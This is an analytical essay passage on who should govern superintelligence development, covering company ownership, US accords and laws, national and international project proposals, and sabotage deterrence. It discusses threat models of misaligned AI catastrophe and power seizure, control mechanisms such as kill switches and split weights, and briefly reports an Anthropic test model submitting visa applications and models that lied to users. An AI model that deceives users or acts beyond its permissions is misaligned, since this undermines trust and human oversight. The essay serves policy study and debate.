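Bostrom's main argument against nationalization is that it would exclude most of humanity. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so a US government project would leave the other 95.8% with no ownership and no vote. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, which is slightly more equal.

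This comparison is better evidence about who would get rich than about who would be in charge. The 0.96 is for some 340 million people with equal stakes, none of whom could do much alone. Under open investment, the richest 1% could own about half of the company, since they own almost half of the world's wealth. Someone who fears rule by a small group should care most about how much the largest owners hold, and by that measure Bostrom's model looks worse on paper. He replies that equal control by all Americans is optimistic, because a handful of officials might actually run a secret national project.

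Politicians and wealthy people who own shares also have a personal reason to oppose seizing the company. Foreign rivals get a share of the profits and some votes, so they have a little less reason to race or resort to sabotage. Bostrom concedes that this isn't enough to make China give up its own projects.

He compares the model with two international alternatives, one based on CERN and the other on Intelsat, the consortium of states that built a global satellite network. Either would require a treaty and a lot of public money, and CERN's openness would be a serious weakness in a laboratory guarding dangerous models from spies. Companies already exist under well-tested laws on property and shareholders' rights. Still, he accepts that other countries might see a joint project as more legitimate, pay less American tax on its profits, and be more willing to close their own projects to support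 it.

Events since Bostrom wrote have moved both toward and away from the model. In 2025 he listed Anthropic among the private companies in which ordinary people could invest only indirectly. Its shares now trade on Nasdaq, and the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that the company repeatedly warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. But in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the national security concerns behind the order undefined. Foreigners may now be able to own shares in Anthropic, but owning them gives little protection against losing access to its models.

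### The oversight that exists

That order shows that Washington can already intervene forcefully, but it has no law specifying when it should. Instead, it has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

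The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four main clauses. Under the first, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure the models don't hack into other systems. Under the second, an internal team checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems. Under the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too. Under the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board is responsible for oversight and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

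The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. For now the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits without anyone knowing which was safer. None of the four clauses requires the auditors to report to the government or the public, so the accord relies heavily on company boards.

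Since June, the federal government has also had a voluntary process for examining frontier models before release. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Voters can hardly judge whether the process works if they can't read its rules. Congress has done little, and the White House may not welcome new bills even after Democrats take over both chambers in January, according to Stanton (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

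State law is binding, but it mostly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

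These laws don't require a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Companies may also treat disclosure as paperwork. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through outside experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also take a model off the European market. These powers give companies a real reason to cooperate, but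 a developer that uses its best model only inside its own offices in California has much less to fear from them.

### If the state needs the company's protection

All of this assumes that the overseer can do without the company it oversees. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI development, thinks that may stop being true. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), she starts by observing that people increasingly need AI to defend against AI. Software developers already use it to find security flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to detect automated fraud, and armies may need it to counter other armies' drones.

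As long as several companies have equally good systems, a government can use one company's AI to guard against another's. Cotra argues that an intelligence explosion could end this safeguard, and that at some point people might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. Cotra's reason is that a short lead matters far more in a fast takeoff. Suppose, for illustration, that some measure of capability doubles every 24 weeks. A company 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival is then about 1.4 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to two weeks, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

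The company could then sell AI that obeys its own chief executive to the police and the army, or keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. That is too few to give a company power over a state, but it is an early sign that the government depends on companies for expertise.

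Defenders of company leadership can reply that the United States already depends on private suppliers for its weapons without being ruled by them. Bostrom explains that the government is the main buyer, places its own staff inside the contractors' plants and can force companies to give its orders priority. This works because officials can check whether a fighter jet does what the contract says. In Cotra's scenario they can't check the AI, because neither human institutions nor any rival's system is good enough to do so.

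Linch, a reader of Cotra's post, doubts that things would get that far. He thinks partial or full nationalization is much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what frontier models are trained to value and when companies can release them. Bostrom also expects a hugely profitable AI company to be a tempting political target. But a government can only seize a company in time if it notices the danger early, and Linch regards nationalization as a new concentration of power.

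Another reader, Nate Sharpe, asks why the world shouldn't avoid reaching the point at which AI matches human researchers. Amodei proposes a milder version of this idea, in which a company must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The company then couldn't turn a short lead into an enormous one so quickly, and its rivals would have time to catch up. The rule would have to cover models that the company never releases, and someone would have to check that companies were following it.

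Keeping several companies evenly matched would also help, but Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves each of them less time for safety work. She prefers to regulate what the leading company may keep to itself and whom its models obey. Bostrom's investor protections could make any of these measures harder to enforce, because a company that keeps weights and data centers abroad to deter an unjust seizure also puts them out of the government's reach when it has good reason to step in.

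## The case for a single national project

A government that fears a company will become too powerful to control could take over the development of superintelligence before that happens. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction that the US government will do this. In *IV. The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expected the government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought letting a San Francisco startup build superintelligence was as absurd as letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

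### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner didn't think the government would have to nationalize the companies outright. They might "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge their efforts, perhaps in a joint venture with the big cloud providers and the state. He compared this with the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Once the most dangerous period was over, companies could develop civilian products, much as Boeing used technology from its military bombers in the 707 airliner.

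His main argument is that elected governments should control superintelligence because he expects it to be the most powerful weapon in the world, at least at first, and democracies decided long ago that elected governments control the military. The US armed forces could already seize power, and he credits old institutions and habits with preventing this, including generals' readiness to refuse illegal orders. He points out that nobody tries to restrain the president's nuclear arsenal by giving private companies their own. He adds that AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them, apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

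An army of autonomous weapons wouldn't need soldiers who can refuse orders, which weakens this argument, and Aschenbrenner himself expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If nonplus is right that heads of government account for over half the risk of extreme power concentration, a project under the president's command deserves at least as much suspicion as one under a company's chief executive. Aschenbrenner sees some of the danger. He notes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

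He thinks security alone would justify a government project. If spies stole the weights, a careful American developer could lose its lead overnight to a less careful foreign one. Stopping a determined Chinese intelligence operation would take intensive vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for data centers, and he doubts a private company could manage it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such an effort, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders can't easily check this claim. The report also mentions that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

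A merged project could use all the country's best chips, and it could slow down without losing to a domestic rival. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for the decisions involved. He imagines officials with ambiguous alignment results deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he is confident that startups would do worse.

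Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, so events can test it. He expected the US government to start late and clumsily, as it did with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi initially got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner also expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to change attitudes around 2026 or 2027. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was at least a mild version of such a demonstration. The government responded with a voluntary accord and a task force, and the leading companies are still separate.

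### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. He had said he would model the task force on the Space Force, a branch of the US military, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). But it is less of a government project than it sounds. It won't work as a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out, and so far it is essentially a committee.

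Clayton leads the group with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, under which the group reviews AI risks and the reporting of hacks and other incidents. It can also recommend how the government could use its existing powers to strengthen its response.

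At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted the charter and started a 120-day clock, which runs out around 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system through which AI companies give early warning of breaches and other problems. The leaders also told companies they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification".

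The Justice Department has since announced its own task force, which coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes an instruction for prosecutors to notify the task force, when it asks, before opening an investigation or seeking charges.

All this could give the White House a better view of what the companies are doing, but officials would still not direct any training run and would have no obvious power to stop one. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which is Aschenbrenner's reason for a national project. The administration accepts that reason but, for now, is leaving the race to the companies.

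### Sanders's public ownership plan

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own a 50% stake in the leading AI companies without taking over their research. In *AI is a Public Resource*, an op-ed first published in the New York Times, Sanders (2026) argues that companies built AI from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth and the decisions. He proposes a one-time 50% tax on the largest companies, paid in stock to a national investment fund.

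He has since introduced the bill, and he estimates that the fund would receive about $7 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*. That would value the companies at roughly $14 trillion in total. Sanders compares the fund to Norway's, which invests the country's oil revenue. But Norway's fund can't hold more than 10% of a listed company, apart from real estate firms, as Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies* notes. Sanders wants voting shares and as many board seats as the private owners have, so that the government can block harmful decisions.

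Half the votes are normally enough to block a proposal but not to pass one, so the government could stop a training run but would need some private support to start one. This resembles the dual veto that Bostrom values, except that both vetoes are inside the company. The plan might also reduce racing without a merger, since the same shareholder could tell every board to slow down. But if the president's appointees vote the shares, one person gets a veto over all the leading developers at once, and would need only a few allies among the private owners to direct them.

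Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a libertarian attack on the plan, rejects the premise that people have a claim to own what is made by learning from their work. It also points out that Trump has already made government ownership seem normal. His administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives Washington unusual power over the company. On the left, *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends government stakes in major companies and argues that critics overlook their civic benefits. As both parties become more open to the idea, partial public ownership may be politically easier to achieve than a full merger.

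### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner considers some form of government project inevitable, which would leave only its design to debate. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on the coup report, disagree in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). The paper accepts that rising costs may reduce the number of developers. But if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both survive. Governments can also get deeply involved through contracts and partnerships while several companies keep developing AGI.

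Davidson and Hadshar use "centralizing" to mean merging all the Western projects or closing all but one, so that only one organization does pre-training. "Western" mostly means American, because they assume that AGI will come too soon for developers outside the United States and China to catch up. A strict licensing system with several developers doesn't count as centralizing. They compare having one project with having several on racing at home, racing with China, concentration of power and the security of model weights.

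#### Racing at home

A single project would have no domestic competitor to beat, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to be a real but perhaps modest benefit. Teams inside one project can race each other, and a government could use regulation to restrain several companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research.

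Commenters on their post were less hopeful about competition. One said he had seen no race to the top on safety, and later observed that people, himself included, had switched to more capable models even though those models blatantly lied. A defender of several projects agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers, and had also become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

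#### Racing with China

The effect on China is much harder to predict, but merging American AI companies could let the United States speed up early and slow down when that matters most. Suppose the country is four months ahead of China and needs a six-month pause to make its most advanced system safe. It can't pause that long without falling behind. If the merger adds six months to its lead, it can take the whole pause and still be four months ahead.

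But China can see the merger and might respond by merging its own developers. If it also gains six months, the American lead is back to four months, and both countries reach the dangerous stage sooner with no extra time for safety. China might also try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

Pooling chips may help less than it seems. If three equal companies each quadruple their computing power every year, merging them triples what one project can use, a one-time gain worth about nine and a half months of growth. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could use up part of that gain. A government that justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically awkward to announce a pause, however large its lead.

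One commenter thought that centralizing would slow progress a lot. His example was nuclear fusion, where he said supporters of one large reactor design won most of the public money for decades and left little for the alternatives. Others replied that fusion had been held back by the lack of better magnets and electronics. Even if he's right about fusion, slower AI progress could help or hurt. It gives everyone more time for alignment research, but it shrinks the American lead if China doesn't slow down too. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that one project could make the race with China either more or less intense.

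#### Concentration of power

They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would hold more resources than any one company does now, and fewer outside experts could expose a secret loyalty in its models. Competing companies have to sell good models to stay in business, whereas a monopoly could keep its best ones to itself. A single project would also work more closely with the White House, because the president could give it more attention than he could give each of five projects.

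Good design could help limit the project's power. The project might do only pre-training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. But a government could reverse these policies, whereas a company that stops selling its models loses money to its rivals. Davidson and Hadshar haven't seen a convincing explanation of what would make a project with that much power respect its checks and balances.

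Competition doesn't always protect against a plot, though. They concede that a chief executive in a fierce race would find it easier to justify skipping the controls that might catch a secret loyalty.

#### Security of the weights

One project has fewer computer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best security people. Several projects may be only as secure as the weakest of them. A commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Say a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. Facing three projects, it has to divide its effort and may also be less keen to steal weights at all, so its chance against each falls to 33%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is then

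1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70, or 70%.

This assumes that the three attempts are independent and that any one theft does as much damage as a theft from the single project. Davidson and Hadshar think a single national project would attract earlier and more serious attacks. A large enough project could even be easier to infiltrate, since a crash program with 1,000 employees has more people to bribe than three companies with 100 each.

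The government could also protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. In the comments on the post, a defender of the analysis guessed that the government could provide very strong security for two to five projects. Each project only has to be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. Davidson and Hadshar find it unclear whether centralizing would reduce theft overall. They think it is more likely to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to overcome better defenses and would have more reason to try.

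#### Their tentative verdict

Davidson and Hadshar guess that a single project would do more harm than good, because the harm from concentrating power would outweigh benefits they consider small or doubtful. They are very unsure of this, and they think the difference between a good and a bad version of either a single project or several matters more than the number of projects.

Their conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who puts it at 50% would accept far more concentration of power to reduce it. They also thought it feasible to regulate the harmful kinds of racing between companies. Two years later, Washington still relies on a voluntary accord, so that assumption looks weaker. But a government that can't write decent rules for AI companies may not run one well either, so it doesn't follow that Washington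 should take over. One commenter opposed an early American project for this reason, expecting Trump to appoint someone who didn't understand the dangers.

### More projects, more chances to fail

One commenter thought the comparison left out an important argument, that having more projects increases the risk of misalignment even if nobody rushes. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned, with each project adding another draw. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophically misaligned system, the chance of at least one is 5% with one project, about 14% with three and about 26% with six.

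He adds that one bad draw does more harm than a good draw can undo, because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them. An aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one might not help much. He would prefer one carefully controlled project that uses its first aligned systems to improve alignment research before drawing again.

People who favor having several projects reply that each new project is also another chance to succeed. One competent developer could find an alignment method that others can copy, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power. They also worry more about a misaligned system with no equals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems.

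Whether several projects are safer than one depends on how many of them must solve alignment. Suppose five projects each have an independent 40% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, so five projects are much better than one if a single success is enough to protect everybody. But the chance that all five succeed is only 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so five are much worse if a single failure is enough to ruin everything. One of the defenders suspected that a single success is enough with today's AI, but that a single failure could be enough to ruin everything once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

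Real projects aren't independent, however. Companies use similar training methods and hire one another's staff, so they may well succeed or fail together, in which case the number of companies matters less. A single project also risks disaster every time it trains a more capable model. If it's racing China, it may take that risk as often as several companies would under strict rules.

### Would rivals sabotage it?

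China might respond to a national project by trying to sabotage it before it succeeded, not just by starting its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that rivals would try to stop any state from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. They would have good reason to, because a state that kept control of its system could dominate them, and one that lost control might get everyone killed.

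Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would first spy on a project, then use hackers or insiders to covertly degrade its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. They think the threat of sabotage already exists and that states should make the standoff more stable. To do so, states would spell out what they would treat as a bid for dominance and build data centers away from cities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence partly because a giant complex in the desert would be easy to see and hit.

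If a rival would strike before the leading country could use its lead, a bigger lead wouldn't give that country time to pause, and much of the case for a national project fails.

Nuclear deterrence is different, though, because a state can wait until missiles have been launched before it retaliates. To deter a rival from building superintelligence, it has to act before the rival succeeds, while nobody is sure how close that is. Jason Ross Arnold discusses this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can count data centers but can't detect a better algorithm, and a rapid intelligence explosion might be over before a government had agreed on what its spies' reports meant. A government might therefore strike at ordinary research or wait too long to act.

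Sabotage might also achieve little. Developers can store copies of the weights elsewhere, and their researchers would still know how to train the model. Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent, so leaders may not believe the threat. Supporters can answer that the threat doesn't have to be certain, because even a moderate chance of losing a trillion-dollar facility might persuade a government to negotiate first.

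Aschenbrenner wants to lock the project down so tightly that Chinese spies learn nothing, but such secrecy would make the standoff more dangerous. If the Chinese government knew the project existed but couldn't tell how far it had got, it would have to guess, and it might attack a project that was still years from success.

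## The case for a coalition of democratic states

One argument for having several governments build superintelligence together is that other countries have less reason to attack a government project if they own part of it and can vote on what it does. Forethought makes a fuller case in a series of research notes, though their author presents the main ones as work in progress and doesn't plan to continue the research.

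### How a project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) assumes that alignment works. In that case, the first project to build AGI has to decide whom the system obeys, and the obvious answer is the project's own governing board. The board would settle any question the system's written rules left unclear, could rewrite those rules, and would control the later systems the AGI helped to build.

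If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project would soon have superintelligence and, unless others stop it in time, a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought thinks the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It would be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. Nobody could force it to hand power back, though it could choose to, for instance by publishing its model weights.

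This depends on the intelligence explosion being fast, lasting long and needing little from outside the project. Forethought claims only that the evidence can't rule out such an explosion. If progress is slower, or if the project still has to buy its chips abroad, other countries keep some bargaining power.

The risk that a project ends up ruling the world also depends on what kind of organization runs it. A company is the least likely to do so, because its own government could take it over. A national project has no government above it, but foreign governments could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got a copy of the weights. Those threats would be weaker against a coalition, which would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. A coalition may therefore be the most likely to end up ruling the world, and its internal rules would have to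 prevent that because outside rivals couldn't.

### Why governments, and why several

Forethought tentatively concludes that the first project should be led by governments, shared among several democracies, and run under temporary rules, with fixed and weighted votes and large benefits for countries outside. It argues that each feature becomes more desirable if the project might result in a world government, not that any of them is desirable overall. The author concedes, for example, that government leadership could concentrate power further, because governments face fewer checks than companies.

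The argument for governments over companies is largely about legitimacy. Company boards and shareholder votes exist to run businesses, and nobody has tested them as a way to govern people. By default, a company's AGI would obey either the chief executive or the company's governance process. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AGI had made him powerful enough. Even if he behaved well, the largest shareholders would hold ultimate power, and they are a small part of society. Elected governments have a far better claim to political power, and democracy is the best way yet tried of controlling it.

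But that record comes from a time when rulers still needed people's cooperation, so democracy is also untested against a leader with an army of machines. Forethought also makes the more practical argument that governments might do better to plan a joint project in advance, because it expects a government to take over any successful private project anyway, in a hurry and without foreign partners.

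Sharing the project also makes it harder for one bad leader to control it. The author illustrates this by giving each democratic leader a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four leaders would have to cooperate to make the coalition autocratic, the chance falls to

0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

This treats the leaders as independent, but democracies can go through bad periods together. Suppose there is a 25% chance of such a period, in which each leader has a 65% chance of being dangerous, and that at other times the chance is only 5%. Each leader is still dangerous 20% of the time overall. The chance that all four are dangerous at once is now

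0.25 × 0.65⁴ + 0.75 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.045, or 4.5%.

That is nearly thirty times the author's figure, though still far below 20%. The result also depends on how many leaders it takes. If one country can outvote all the others, one leader is enough, and the coalition gives no protection.

### Why only democracies

Forethought doubts that the United States would ever accept an equal global vote, and fears that pressing for one might push it to go alone. It also argues that representing everyone would add little. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions of voters to all eight billion people multiplies it by only about ten. This comparison makes some sense if the aim is a range of moral views among the people deciding, but it is unlikely to satisfy the seven billion or so people who would have no vote.

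The most controversial argument is that a global vote might favor authoritarian rule. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of military rule or a strong leader for their own country. It puts the figure at 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

The original survey doesn't clearly support this. In Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), 31% is the median for all 24 countries, which range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% figure doesn't appear there. It may come from weighting countries by population, since India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, but the author doesn't explain the calculation. A population-weighted figure would be right for judging a one-person-one-vote system, but if each country has one vote, the 31% median is more informative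 and much less alarming.

Pew Research Center found more support for authoritarian systems in middle-income countries than in rich ones, but such support was also common among some groups in the coalition's likely members. In the United States, 38% of adults under 30 supported such a system, as did 47% of Britons with below-median incomes. Support for autocracy had also risen significantly in Germany and South Korea, according to The Independent. Still, few people anywhere seemed eager to abolish their democracy. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve it, no more than 1% in any country proposed replacing it with a nondemocratic system.

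### The Intelsat precedent

The proposed project is modeled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium. In the 1960s, the United States had the technology and money to build a global satellite network by itself. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government chose not to because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, particularly in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries.

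Congress set up a company called COMSAT in 1962, and two years later the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia that created Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965. By 1969 its satellites covered the globe, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Each country's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, which stopped the Europeans from blocking them indefinitely. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

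Intelsat's permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. This is the most encouraging part of the precedent, because the United States gave up its majority through a negotiation it had promised in advance. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to give up control of AGI if its lead were growing. Armies also had their own satellite systems and could manage without Intelsat, while an AGI project might own the most important military technology.

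America's allies would have more to bargain with over AI than they had over satellites. The United States needed little foreign technology for its satellites, but its AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines.

### What the project would monopolize

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Companies could too, but they would have no votes. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join.

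Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty under which members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's reporting threshold. They would also have to let inspectors verify that the model wasn't being given the ability to automate much AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage.

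The monopoly would therefore cover only the training of the most powerful models. Its main purpose is to give the project more time. Without close competitors, the project could pause for a few months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or develop helpful uses of AI before military ones. The huge training runs would bring AGI sooner, but the author would gladly accept that in exchange for being able to stop and start.

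### Could the largest member act alone?

Under the draft treaty, the United States gets 52% of the shares and the other founders get 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for all countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members. The remaining 23% is for sale. Votes are proportional to shares. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, while major ones need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

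In an invented example of such rules, four founding countries share 100 votes: A has 55, B has 20, C has 15 and D has 10. Two-thirds of the votes rounds up to 67, and two-thirds of the countries rounds up to three.

| Countries in favor | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | Passes | Fails |
| A and B | 75 | Passes | Fails (only two countries) |
| A, C and D | 80 | Passes | Passes |
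| B, C and D | 45 | Fails | Fails (too few votes) |

A can settle any ordinary question alone, and the others can't pass anything without it. For a major decision, A needs the support of any two of the others.

Much therefore depends on which decisions count as major. The list in Forethought's draft includes deploying a model, releasing its weights, amending the treaty and setting limits on the AI's constitution, which should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. The United States couldn't make these decisions alone, but it could largely decide the timing and size of training runs, which aren't on the list, although the members would agree a safety policy by supermajority.

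The draft also has a possible loophole. If companies bought all of the 23% on sale, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is a two-thirds majority on its own. The only remaining check on major decisions would be the rule that six of the nine founders must agree.

### Holding the United States to the rules

Voting rules won't help if the United States takes over the data centers after building AGI. Forethought proposes putting half of the data centers in other founding countries and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding countries, if this is technically feasible. Secret sharing, for example, can divide a key into nine pieces so that any six unlock the weights but any five reveal nothing about the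 key.

These protections have gaps. A data center needs usable weights to run a model, so a government that seized one might be able to copy them. A kill switch works only if somebody notices the seizure in time. The author also suspects that the US government wouldn't accept kill switches, and proposes a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. In 2025 Forethought left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage, and that remains the hardest question for the proposal.

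Allies would have more influence before AGI exists. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, or start a rival project of their own, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Forethought thinks the United States might agree without much pressure, since it would keep control of most decisions, share the costs and secure its supply of chips. Forethought considers a deal more likely if American leaders take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but thinks they probably won't.

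Current American policy is an obstacle to the proposal, which needs half of the project's computing power to be outside the United States. In November Trump said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### The countries left out

A country outside the coalition might steal the weights, neglect safety in order to catch up, or bomb the data centers. Forethought wants to make cooperation more attractive. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused to cooperate would lose all AI-related trade.

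China might be hard to persuade to accept this bargain, because it would get only about 0.9% of the shares, compared with 52% for the United States. Half of the 10% for countries in good standing is divided equally among them and half by population, and China has roughly 17% of the world's people. It could buy more shares, and even 0.9% might be worth an enormous sum after an intelligence explosion. But China would have to rely on a promise to respect its sovereignty from a body strong enough to break that promise.

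Sharing the project also creates security problems. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make a multilateral project undesirable. Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a small group of founders. That would help, but there would still be more people who could be bribed across nine governments than in one.

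### Still a monopoly

People who distrust a single national project may also distrust a single international one. If its AI were misaligned, or its members agreed to abuse their power, there would be no competitor to stop them. Supporters reply that each government would insist on checks because it would fear being pushed aside by the others. They also want the first arrangement to be temporary. Forethought's draft delays permanent rules so that people can design them with AI's help, but requires them within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

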